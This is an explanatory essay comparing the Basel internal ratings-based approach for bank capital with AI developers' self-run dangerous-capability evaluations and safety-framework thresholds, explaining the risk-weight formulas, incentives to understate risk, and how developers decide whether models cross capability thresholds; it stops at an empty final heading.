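# Bank internal risk models and developer-run AI evaluations as self-measured triggers

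## Rules that depend on the regulated party's own measurements

A self-measured trigger is a rule whose consequences depend on a quantity that the party bound by the rule measures itself. Many large banks estimate how risky their own loans are, and those estimates help set how much capital the law requires them to hold. Since 2023, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have set similar rules for themselves. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, and the results influence which safeguards they apply. Bank supervisors have had about two decades to see how such rules work in practice and to add checks. AI oversight is much newer, and it is unclear how many of those checks could apply to it.

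### Bank capital and the capital ratio

A bank lends mostly borrowed money. When its borrowers stop paying, its loans lose value, but its debts to depositors and bondholders stay the same. Capital is the part of the bank's funding, chiefly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses first. Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn against picturing capital as cash set aside, because it is a source of funding, not an asset. A bank with capital of 10 can lose up to 10 and still have enough assets to cover its debts.

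If a bank's losses exceed its capital, people other than its shareholders suffer too. The British government had to bail out several banks in the 2008 crisis, and the Bank of England's *What is capital?* blames the country's deepest recession in 80 years on a banking system with too little capital. Governments therefore set a minimum amount of capital that banks must have.

Total assets are a poor guide to how much capital a bank should be required to hold. Himino (2004), in *Basel II*, gives the example of a bank with $100 billion of assets, which could be risk-free cash or high-risk securities. Himino was then secretary general of the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international capital standards. Under those standards, a bank multiplies each exposure, such as a loan or a bond, by a weight meant to reflect its risk. The sum, with additions for trading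 and operational risks, is the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA). The capital ratio is capital divided by RWA.

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets minimum total capital at 8% of RWA "at all times". At least 4.5 percentage points of that must be common equity, meaning ordinary shares and retained profits. Above the minimum is a buffer of another 2.5% of RWA in common equity. Under the Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, a bank that has used part of the buffer can operate as normal but must retain some of its earnings, which limits dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The share it must retain rises as the buffer shrinks, from 40% when the bank is just short of the full buffer to 60%, 80% and finally 100% when the buffer is nearly gone. The Committee kept the first step low so that banks would not treat the top of the buffer as the real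 minimum.

Falling below the minimum is more serious than falling short of the buffer. In New Zealand, according to a central bank text that RegAlert reposted, a bank short of its buffer faces escalating pressure to rebuild it but has not breached the conditions of its registration. A bank below the minimum has broken a binding requirement, and its supervisor can order it to raise capital or, as a last resort, close it.

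Suppose a bank has capital of 10, all of it common equity, and reports RWA of 100, giving it a capital ratio of 10%. The minimum requirement uses 8 percentage points, leaving 2 for a buffer of 2.5, so the bank must retain 40% of its earnings. The bank then revises its risk estimates and reports RWA of 80.

| | RWA reported as 100 | RWA reported as 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 10 | 10 |
| Capital ratio | 10% | 12.5% |
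| Points above the 8% minimum | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Share of earnings it may pay out | at most 60% | no limit |

(The example leaves out the extra buffers for the largest banks and for credit booms.) The bank has the same loans, and its shareholders' money would absorb as much loss as before. It is no safer, yet the limit on dividends has gone. The lower figure may be more accurate if the earlier estimates were too cautious, but nobody can tell from the ratio whether they were.

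### Why Basel II let banks use their own estimates

The first international agreement, Basel I of 1988, left banks little room for such revisions because the Committee fixed the weights itself. The weights were crude, with only five asset classes and the same 100% weight for every company loan in good standing (Plosser and Santos, 2014, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*). At a minimum ratio of 8%, a bank needed 8 of capital for every 100 it lent to such a company.

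Jackson (2001), in *Bank capital standards*, compared that flat 8% with the Bank of England's estimates of the loss that a loan portfolio would exceed in only 0.3% of years. The estimate was 0.13% for borrowers with the top credit rating, AAA, 2.95% for BBB borrowers, and 24.01% for the very weak CCC group. The 8% requirement was therefore many times what the risk seemed to warrant for loans to the safest companies, but only a third of what it seemed to warrant for loans to the weakest. This gave banks a reason to sell their best loans and keep the rest. Jackson thought this was probably one cause of the American boom in securitisation, the packaging of loans for sale to investors. By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had about $200 billion of such securities outstanding, excluding mortgages, equal to more than a quarter of their loans.

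Finer risk weights required more detailed information about borrowers. Credit rating agencies could supply some of it, but in many countries they rated few companies, and Jackson doubted that they knew more about a borrower than the bank that had lent to it. Supervisors had let banks use their own models for trading risk since 1996, and the Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) extended the idea to loans. Approved banks could estimate quantities such as a borrower's probability of default, and a regulatory formula turned the estimates into risk weights. The Committee set minimum standards to protect the integrity of the estimates. It also said that it wanted capital requirements to give banks an incentive to adopt the more advanced methods.

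Rules that rely on a bank's own risk measurements had a clear weakness from the start. Himino wrote in 2004 that a figure for the loss a bank should exceed only one year in a thousand can mean anything, depending on the assumptions and inputs behind it.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

AI developers have nothing like a capital ratio. Instead, several have published a safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to what their models can do. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), The AI Downside's critical overview of the industry's promises, lists the main three as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the original design of Anthropic's policy, according to the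 research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels, matched each with protections, and committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models Anthropic promises, among other things, automated filters on what users can obtain, limits on who gets exemptions from them, and security against theft of the model. The promise is narrower than it used to be. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says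 it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if the company determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. On 10 November 2026, it told investors in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, and had called the assessment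 uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research, but both required a great deal of judgement. The case is also some evidence against the suspicion that developers who measure themselves will avoid reporting that they have met a threshold, although fast progress is also a selling point in a document for investors.

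Developers run these tests, known as evaluations, themselves for practical reasons. They have the model before anyone else does, and some models never leave the company. They also employ many of the people who know how to test models. Much of the relevant detail is secret, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that much of the secrecy is legitimate. Speed also matters because, as the paper notes, developers keep changing their systems, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

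This resembles the argument for internal ratings, which also rested on who had the information. Brundage and colleagues do not think it justifies leaving evaluation entirely to developers. Companies in other industries routinely show confidential material to financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms. They also think outsiders have good reason to distrust firms "checking their own homework". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, reports that the company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. Amodei also proposes legislation on testing and auditing.

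### The common structure

In both fields the regulated party designs the measurement, carries it out, and bears a cost that depends on the result. A bank builds a rating model and applies it to its borrowers, and the ratings affect how much capital it needs. A developer picks the tests, decides how much effort to spend on drawing out the model's full ability, and judges whether the result crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer has to pay for safeguards and may have to delay a product. These costs can be large. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company chose to do this, but a developer whose evaluation came out badly could face a similar cost.

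Plosser and Santos explain why supervisors should worry that banks will underreport risk. Capital rules make it expensive for a bank to report higher risk. Banks have discretion in how they use their models, and when Plosser and Santos wrote, there was no specified penalty for a model that performed poorly. Departments within a bank also gain from looking safe, because head office allocates capital among them. Plosser and Santos connect the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its reliability once people use it as a target. These incentives establish a motive, but data are needed to show whether banks acted on it, and the same is true of AI developers.

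Almost any regulated firm reports something about itself, so a trigger counts as self-measured here only if the rule gives the firm latitude in how it measures. Banks that use internal estimates have this latitude, since two of them can assign different risk weights to identical loans to the same company and both comply. Under the standardised approach, a bank still adds up its own loans, but the regulator sets the risk weights, so both banks must use the same one. AI developers have even more latitude than banks. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

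### Graded ratios and yes-or-no thresholds

A bank's capital ratio moves continuously, and limits on its payouts tighten in steps as the ratio falls. Most AI thresholds are yes-or-no, with stronger safeguards applying only if a model has the dangerous ability. A bank therefore gains a little from every small reduction in reported risk-weighted assets (RWA), whatever its ratio, while a developer gains nothing by understating a result far below the threshold and a great deal by understating one right at it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes graded safety buffers for AI on the Basel model, partly because hard cut-offs are easier to game. Mehta acknowledges that the inputs would be estimates but argues that RWA are also estimates and have still proved useful.

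Developers themselves have begun to make their thresholds less abrupt. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Google has added tiers that it tracks below its critical thresholds for weapons-related abilities and for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Anthropic says in its policy that earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards might make sense for automated research.

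Bank capital rules and AI safety frameworks also differ in who writes them. The Basel Committee cannot bind a bank, but national authorities turn its standards into law. In the United States, a Federal Reserve regulation bars some institutions from paying dividends or discretionary bonuses in a quarter if their recent retained income is negative and their capital buffer was below 2.5% at the end of the previous quarter. AI safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, but developers still write the thresholds.

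AI developers also revise their thresholds quickly. The Basel Committee took six years over Basel II and received more than 200 comment letters on the last draft alone. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The changes listed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) since the previous report include updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revision can be reasonable, since nobody in 2023 knew enough to set permanent thresholds, and Karnofsky (2026) points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy. But it lets a developer change the threshold as well as the evaluation, a freedom no bank has. A bank can improve its capital ratio by raising capital, shedding risk or working on its risk estimates, but it cannot change the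 8% minimum.

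## How a bank's own estimates become a capital requirement

Basel II lets banks use their own estimates for loans under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. With its supervisor's permission, a bank sorts its borrowers into grades, estimates from past data how often they default and how much it loses when they do, adds a margin for error, and puts the results into the regulator's formula. The approach covered about 58% of performing loans and other exposures at the European Union's largest banks in mid-2025, according to the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks (EBA (2026)).

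This division of labour was a compromise. Gordy (2002), in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, recounts that in 1999 the Basel Committee studied whether it could set banks' capital requirements using their own models of their whole loan portfolios. The Committee found that the results would not be comparable enough between banks, and that there was too little data to validate the main assumptions. It therefore let banks supply the inputs but not the model. Gordy, an economist at the Federal Reserve, expected the quality of the banks' default estimates to be the hardest empirical problem for supervisors.

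### From borrowers to estimates

The bank first grades every company, government and other bank it lends to. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* requires at least seven grades for borrowers that are not in default and one for those that are. Someone who does not gain from making the loan must assign or approve the grade, and the bank must refresh it at least once a year. A statistical model can do most of the grading, but staff must account for relevant information the model leaves out. Banks instead sort loans to households and very small businesses into pools with similar features.

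The bank then estimates a probability of default (PD) for each grade, the chance that a borrower in that grade defaults within a year. It must use a long-run average of yearly default rates that counts every borrower equally, whatever the size of the loan. The default rates can come from the bank's own records, from records that several banks pool, or from a rating agency whose grades the bank matches to its own. The bank can also average the predictions of a statistical model.

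Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt the bank loses if the borrower defaults. It includes the cost of collecting the debt and a discount for money that arrives late, so it can be higher than the loss in the bank's accounts. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe if it defaulted. If a company has used 60 million of a 100 million credit line, and the bank expects it to draw half of the rest before it defaults, the EAD is 80 million.

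All these estimates are likely to contain errors, so the bank must add a margin of conservatism to them. The margin must be larger where the data and methods are weaker, but the Committee gives no figure for it.

### The foundation and advanced versions

The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* has two versions. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the PD, and the regulator generally sets the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates LGD and EAD and calculates the loan's maturity. Loans to households have no foundation version, so a bank that uses internal ratings for them must estimate PD, LGD and EAD.

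Under Basel II, a bank using the foundation approach applied a loss given default (LGD) of 45% to an ordinary unsecured loan to a company. The rules on risk components in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* now set 40% for most companies and keep 45% for governments, banks and other financial firms. They set 75% for subordinated loans, which rank behind a borrower's other debts.

The Committee's 2017 reforms also barred banks from using the advanced version for companies in groups with annual revenue above €500 million, or for other banks and financial firms. These borrowers seldom default, so a lender has few past losses from which to estimate an LGD. The change is already visible in Europe, where the EBA reports that lending under the foundation version rose materially from the start of 2025.

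### The formula for company loans

For a loan to a company that is not in default, the capital requirement per unit of exposure, K, is:

K = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity adjustment

RWA = 12.5 × K × EAD

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and N⁻¹ does the reverse. R measures how strongly the borrower's fortunes depend on the economy.

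The long expression inside N converts the bank's PD, an average over good and bad years, into a default probability for a very bad year. Gordy illustrates the difference with a borrower whose chance of default is 2% in a recession, 1% in ordinary times and 0.4% in an expansion. If recessions and expansions each have a probability of one in four, the PD is the average, 1.1%. The formula starts with this average and derives the default probability for a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse.

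The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) traces the method to a 1974 model by the economist Robert Merton. In that model, a company defaults if its assets turn out to be worth less than it owes, and changes in the value of the assets follow a normal distribution. A PD of 1% then means the company defaults if its assets do worse than expected by more than 2.33 standard deviations.

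Oldrich Vasicek extended Merton's model to a portfolio of loans. In his version, part of each company's result comes from the economy, which affects all borrowers, and the rest comes from the company's own luck. The economy has a weight of √R and luck has a weight of √(1 − R). For a PD of 1%, R is about 0.193, so the weights are 0.44 and 0.90.

In the one-in-a-thousand year, the economy is 3.09 standard deviations below normal. Multiplied by 0.44, this pushes every company 1.36 standard deviations towards default. A company that could have absorbed a fall of 2.33 can now absorb only 0.97 more. Dividing by 0.90 gives 1.08, and a company has a 14% chance of its own luck being at least that bad. A borrower whose average chance of default is 1% therefore has a 14% chance in the bad year.

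The formula then subtracts the PD, because capital is for losses beyond those the bank expects. Banks are supposed to cover expected losses through the interest they charge and through provisions, the sums they set aside for bad debts. Multiplying by LGD converts the default rate into a loss rate.

The regulator sets R with a formula of its own:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

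R falls from 24% for the safest companies towards 12% for the riskiest, because riskier companies more often fail for reasons of their own. R is up to 4 percentage points lower for companies with annual sales below €50 million. The current risk-weight functions in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* raise it by a quarter for loans to large financial firms. The Committee based the values for companies on default data from supervisors in the G10 countries. For household loans, it inferred the values partly from the capital that large banks' own models assigned to such loans.

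The last term allows for the length of the loan, M, in years:

Maturity adjustment = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

A longer loan gives the borrower's credit quality more time to decline. The maturity adjustment equals 1 for a one-year loan and rises with the length of the loan, more steeply for safe borrowers because their credit quality can decline further. With a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, the risk weight is 73% for a one-year loan and 124% for a five-year loan.

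Finally, 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%. It scales K times the exposure up to RWA, so applying the 8% minimum to RWA gives K times the exposure again.

### Why one factor, and why 99.9%

Summing up the economy in a single number is unrealistic, but the Committee did so because it wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan. It thought that taking the rest of the portfolio into account would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. Gordy had shown that capital can be calculated loan by loan only if a single common factor drives all joint defaults and no loan is more than a tiny share of the portfolio. Gordy worked out a simple correction for portfolios with some large loans but found none for the single-factor assumption, and called that assumption "empirically untenable" but unavoidable in rules of this kind.

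As a result, a bank that lends only to property developers faces the same requirement on each loan as a bank that lends the same amounts to equally risky companies in twenty industries. The Committee calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks and left supervisors to deal with the others.

The Basel Committee also chose the 99.9% level, which means that losses should exceed a bank's capital only once in a thousand years on average. The Committee said it set the level so high because some of what counts as capital absorbs losses less well than shareholders' money does, and because banks' estimates of PD, LGD and EAD would inevitably contain errors.

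The capital requirement gives some protection even when a bank's estimate is too low. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.5% for a portfolio of one-year loans whose true PD is 1%. Its capital and provisions cover a default rate of 9.8% in the bad year, when they should cover 14%. If the Committee's model is right about everything else, defaults would exceed 9.8% about once in 250 years, which is still rare but four times as often as the Committee intended.

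### A worked example

For example, a bank might lend 100 million to a large company for 2.5 years, with a loss given default (LGD) of 45%. The bank could estimate the borrower's probability of default (PD) at either 1% or 0.5%.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default probability in the bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| After subtracting the PD | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Multiplied by the LGD of 45% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
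| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| K | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital at the 8% minimum | 7.4 million | 5.6 million |

These risk weights match the official illustrations in the annexes to Basel II, which open with *The 15% of Tier 1 Limit on Innovative Instruments*, by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Committee's host. Basel II also allowed for a scaling factor to keep the total capital requirement for banks broadly unchanged, and the BIS text gave 1.06 as the best estimate. The example omits this factor, which the Committee has since dropped.

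Under Basel I the bank would have needed 8 million for this loan whatever the PD. The new formula gives a loan to a company roughly the old 100% weight if the company's PD is about 1.3%, so any lower estimate requires less capital than Basel I did. Lowering the estimate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the requirement by 1.8 million, or about a quarter. Halving the PD does not halve the requirement because R and the maturity adjustment both rise as the PD falls, and because the bad-year default probability falls by a smaller proportion than the PD.

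Unlike with PD, the capital requirement is directly proportional to LGD, so a bank that halves its LGD halves its requirement. In the annexes, lowering the LGD from 45% to 25% for mortgages with a PD of 1% reduces the risk weight from 56.40% to 31.33%, a fall of four-ninths in both. For the company loan above, lowering the LGD from 45% to 36% would save 1.5 million, almost as much as halving the PD. The requirement is also proportional to EAD.

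The regulator's formula converts a bank's average probability of default (PD) into a bad-year PD, but it does not make a similar adjustment to loss given default (LGD). The Basel Committee considered one but decided against it because banks' methods for estimating LGD were still evolving. A bank using the advanced approach must therefore estimate for itself how much higher its losses on defaulted loans would be in a downturn, and any optimism in that estimate directly lowers its capital requirement.

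### The choices left to the bank

The bank has no say over the formula, R or the 99.9% level, but it has a good deal over the inputs.

| Choice | What the Basel rules require | What the bank still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of default | More than 90 days late on a material debt, or unlikely to pay in full | When a borrower who is still paying has become unlikely to pay |
| Length of data history | At least five years for PD and seven for LGD on companies; longer if relevant data exist | Which older data are still relevant |
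| Calibration to the economic cycle | A mix of good and bad years for PD; downturn conditions for LGD where they matter | Which mix is representative, and how severe a downturn to assume |
| Treatment of scarce data | More caution; outside data and models allowed | Which substitute to use and how to match it to the bank's own grades |
| Margin of conservatism | Larger where errors are likely to be larger | How large |

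The two PDs in the worked example could differ only because they use different lengths of default history. Suppose an average of 0.5% of a grade's borrowers defaulted each year over the past five years, and 1.5% a year over the five years before that, which included a recession. Ten years of data give a PD of 1%, and the most recent five give 0.5%. The rules favour the longer period, but they also require the data to come from lending standards comparable to the bank's present ones. A bank that tightened its standards after the recession can therefore reasonably argue for giving the older years less weight. It also has an incentive to find that argument convincing, because the lower PD reduces its capital requirement by 1.8 million per loan.

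A stricter-looking definition of default can lower an advanced bank's capital requirement while raising a foundation bank's. Suppose an advanced bank starts to count as defaults some borrowers who run into trouble but eventually repay everything. The number of defaults rises by half, so the PD goes from 1% to 1.5%. Total losses stay the same, so the average loss per default falls from 45% to 30%. Expected losses are unchanged, but if the bank's downturn LGD falls in line with the average, its risk weight drops from 92% to 70%. A foundation bank that made the same change would see its risk weight rise to 106%, because its LGD is fixed.

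Judgement matters most in a low-default portfolio, a set of borrowers that default so rarely that past data are weak evidence of their true PD. If a grade has 200 borrowers and five years of records, and defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none is 37% when the true PD is 0.1% and 61% when it is 0.05%, so a record without defaults does little to distinguish the two PDs. For a loan like the one in the example, the official risk weights at these PDs are 29.65% and 19.65%, so a bank that settles on the lower PD needs a third less capital. The formula is also steepest at low PDs, so this cut of 0.05 percentage points lowers the risk weight by 10 percentage points, about as much as a cut from 5% to 4% does for a weak borrower.

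Banks estimate default probabilities separately for their accounts, and comparing these with the regulatory estimates gives some idea of how far reasonable estimates can differ. Accounting rules require no margin of conservatism, and the accounting estimates follow current economic conditions more closely. The EBA compared the two estimates for company loans under the advanced version at the end of 2024. At the median bank, the accounting estimate was 81% of the regulatory one, which fits with the extra caution that capital rules require. But at a quarter of the banks, the accounting estimate was at least 12% higher than the regulatory one.

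### Which choices later rules narrowed

The EBA began a programme in 2016 to make banks' methods more alike. Since January 2021, EU banks have had to follow common guidelines on what counts as a default, with a common test of when a late payment is large enough to matter. Guidelines on estimating PD and LGD have applied to most models since January 2022, along with rules on how to identify a downturn and reflect it in LGD. The 2017 Basel reforms, which the EU began to apply in 2025, limit banks' choices more directly. They stop banks from using their own estimates of LGD and EAD for large companies and financial firms, and they set minimum values for many of the remaining estimates.

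Compliance has taken longer than planned. In September 2025 some EU banks were still using models that did not fully meet the guidelines, and supervisors did not expect to finish some portfolios until 2026. Part of the delay comes from the approval process, since a bank that has rebuilt a model may still be waiting for permission to use it.

The EU now regulates the definition of default more tightly than the other four choices. Banks still differ in the length of their data history, their calibration method and their margin of conservatism. The EBA names all three as possible reasons why banks with similar default records report different PDs, and it plans to investigate over the next few years how much each contributes.

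## How a developer's tests become a threshold decision

A bank puts its estimates into the regulator's formula and gets a capital requirement. AI developers have no comparable formula, so people have to decide whether the scores, expert opinions and anecdotes from their tests together show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same steps. The developer describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and defines a capability threshold to match. It picks tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, tries to get the model's best performance on them, and scores the results. Its experts weigh the scores and allow for error. Its executives then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and which safeguards it needs.

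### Threat scenarios and the wording of thresholds

The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts from a scenario. A team has millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates, and it wants a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic thinks the main obstacle for such a team is expertise that only a small number of specialists have, perhaps hundreds. A model meets the threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-2, if it can take the place of one of those specialists from the design of the weapon to its use. (CB-1 covers help with known weapons.)

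Before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI set two alternative conditions for Critical, its highest threshold for cyberattacks. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. The wording leaves OpenAI to judge how many systems count as "many" and how good their defences must be.

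A threshold for helpfulness also needs a baseline. Anthropic compares its models with a world with only the AI of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the help with weapons that novices get from a model with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because a developer that compared each model with the previous one might find only small improvements and never reach a threshold.

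### Tasks that stand in for the real thing

Developers test whether a model helps people build a weapon by using proxy tasks, which require some of the same skills but are safe to carry out. In cybersecurity, the proxy can be very close to the real activity, since testers can have a model attack real software in a closed environment and see whether the attack works. In biology, proxies are less like the real activity. For example, one of Anthropic's exercises involves bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people.

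Grading a written plan for such an exercise measures how well the model searches the literature and designs experiments. It provides much less evidence about whether a team could carry out the plan in a laboratory, obtain the materials or keep the project secret. Scores can therefore overstate the danger, but they can also understate it if the graders want a more polished plan than an attacker would need.

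Anthropic's original policy relied on tests specified in advance. In 2024 the company switched to requiring a reasoned case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons, but outsiders can check that a developer kept to its tests and pass marks only if it specified them before seeing the results. Otherwise, they have to trust that it would have chosen the same tests whatever the outcome.

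Judgement has also become harder to avoid as models have improved. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### How effort changes the score

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring the ability out. Testers can bring out an ability, which is called elicitation, by prompting the model to reason step by step, giving it tools, letting it try many times, or training it further on similar tasks. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

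The effect is easiest to measure in cybersecurity, where an attack either works or fails. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an AI agent's results on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. They limited themselves to eight hours on one advanced AI chip, a budget that a minor criminal could afford.

The UK's AI Security Institute (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, varied the amount of text that models could read and write during simulated attacks on computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs money to raise the limit, but no special skill. Newer models also did much better with the limit held at 10 million tokens. The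 average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026.

A score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and how far it falls below the model's actual ability depends partly on how much the developer spent on testing. Two developers could test the same model on the same tasks and honestly report quite different results.

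Anthropic's 2023 policy set a minimum of 1% of computing power for elicitation. The 2024 version replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort that real attackers would make, and version 3.4 contains neither rule. Anthropic also disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

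### Safety margins and the burden of proof

Developers have reason to treat a model as dangerous somewhat before it reaches a threshold, because tests miss some abilities and people find better ways to use a model after its release. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model could pass only if one trained with about six times that much effective compute would still fall short of the threshold.

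The buffer proved hard to apply. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. It then dropped the numerical buffer, saying the science was too immature to support one.

Google DeepMind has used alert levels for a similar purpose. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level.

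Another way to allow for error is to require proof that a model is below the threshold, rather than proof that it has crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for its Claude Opus 4 model. It had not established that the model met the threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Later that year, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence". OpenAI used this standard again in 2026 when it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

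Requiring a developer to show that a model is safe has an effect like a bank's margin of conservatism, because weaker evidence leads to a more cautious result. Anthropic's recent decisions on CB-2 follow a different pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, but still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

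### Who decides, and what follows

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who elect some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being risky too.

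At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. At Google DeepMind, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are under control, before any broad release. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest changes but still finds too little accountability to outsiders. Outsiders do contribute evidence. For example, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

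A bank that falls short of its buffer must retain a set share of its earnings. Anthropic's old promise to hold back models it could not make safe enough, still present in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), came closer to that. The 2026 policy ties much less to a threshold:

- If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and send governments recommendations on detecting and responding to the threat.
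- If a model crosses the AI research threshold, Anthropic will pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports.
- Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment only in certain situations involving models past the AI research threshold. One is that it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them.

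Anthropic's reason is that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Anthropic can still pause when the policy does not require it, as the pause on releases that Eadicicco reported in November shows. But an outsider can no longer tell from a threshold result alone whether development will stop.

OpenAI's framework is stricter as written. It requires safeguards before a model rated High is released. For a model rated Critical, the 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. However, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

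GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it broadly (OpenAI, 2026). This can be consistent with the company's Preparedness Framework if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI also decides what counts as good enough. In May 2026, the company published a separate document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

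Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies critical capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. Google DeepMind (2025) says it starts applying safeguards before a model reaches such a level, and that its assessments end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The main fixed consequence of reaching a level is therefore a review, and the reviewers have considerable freedom in deciding the outcome.

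### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

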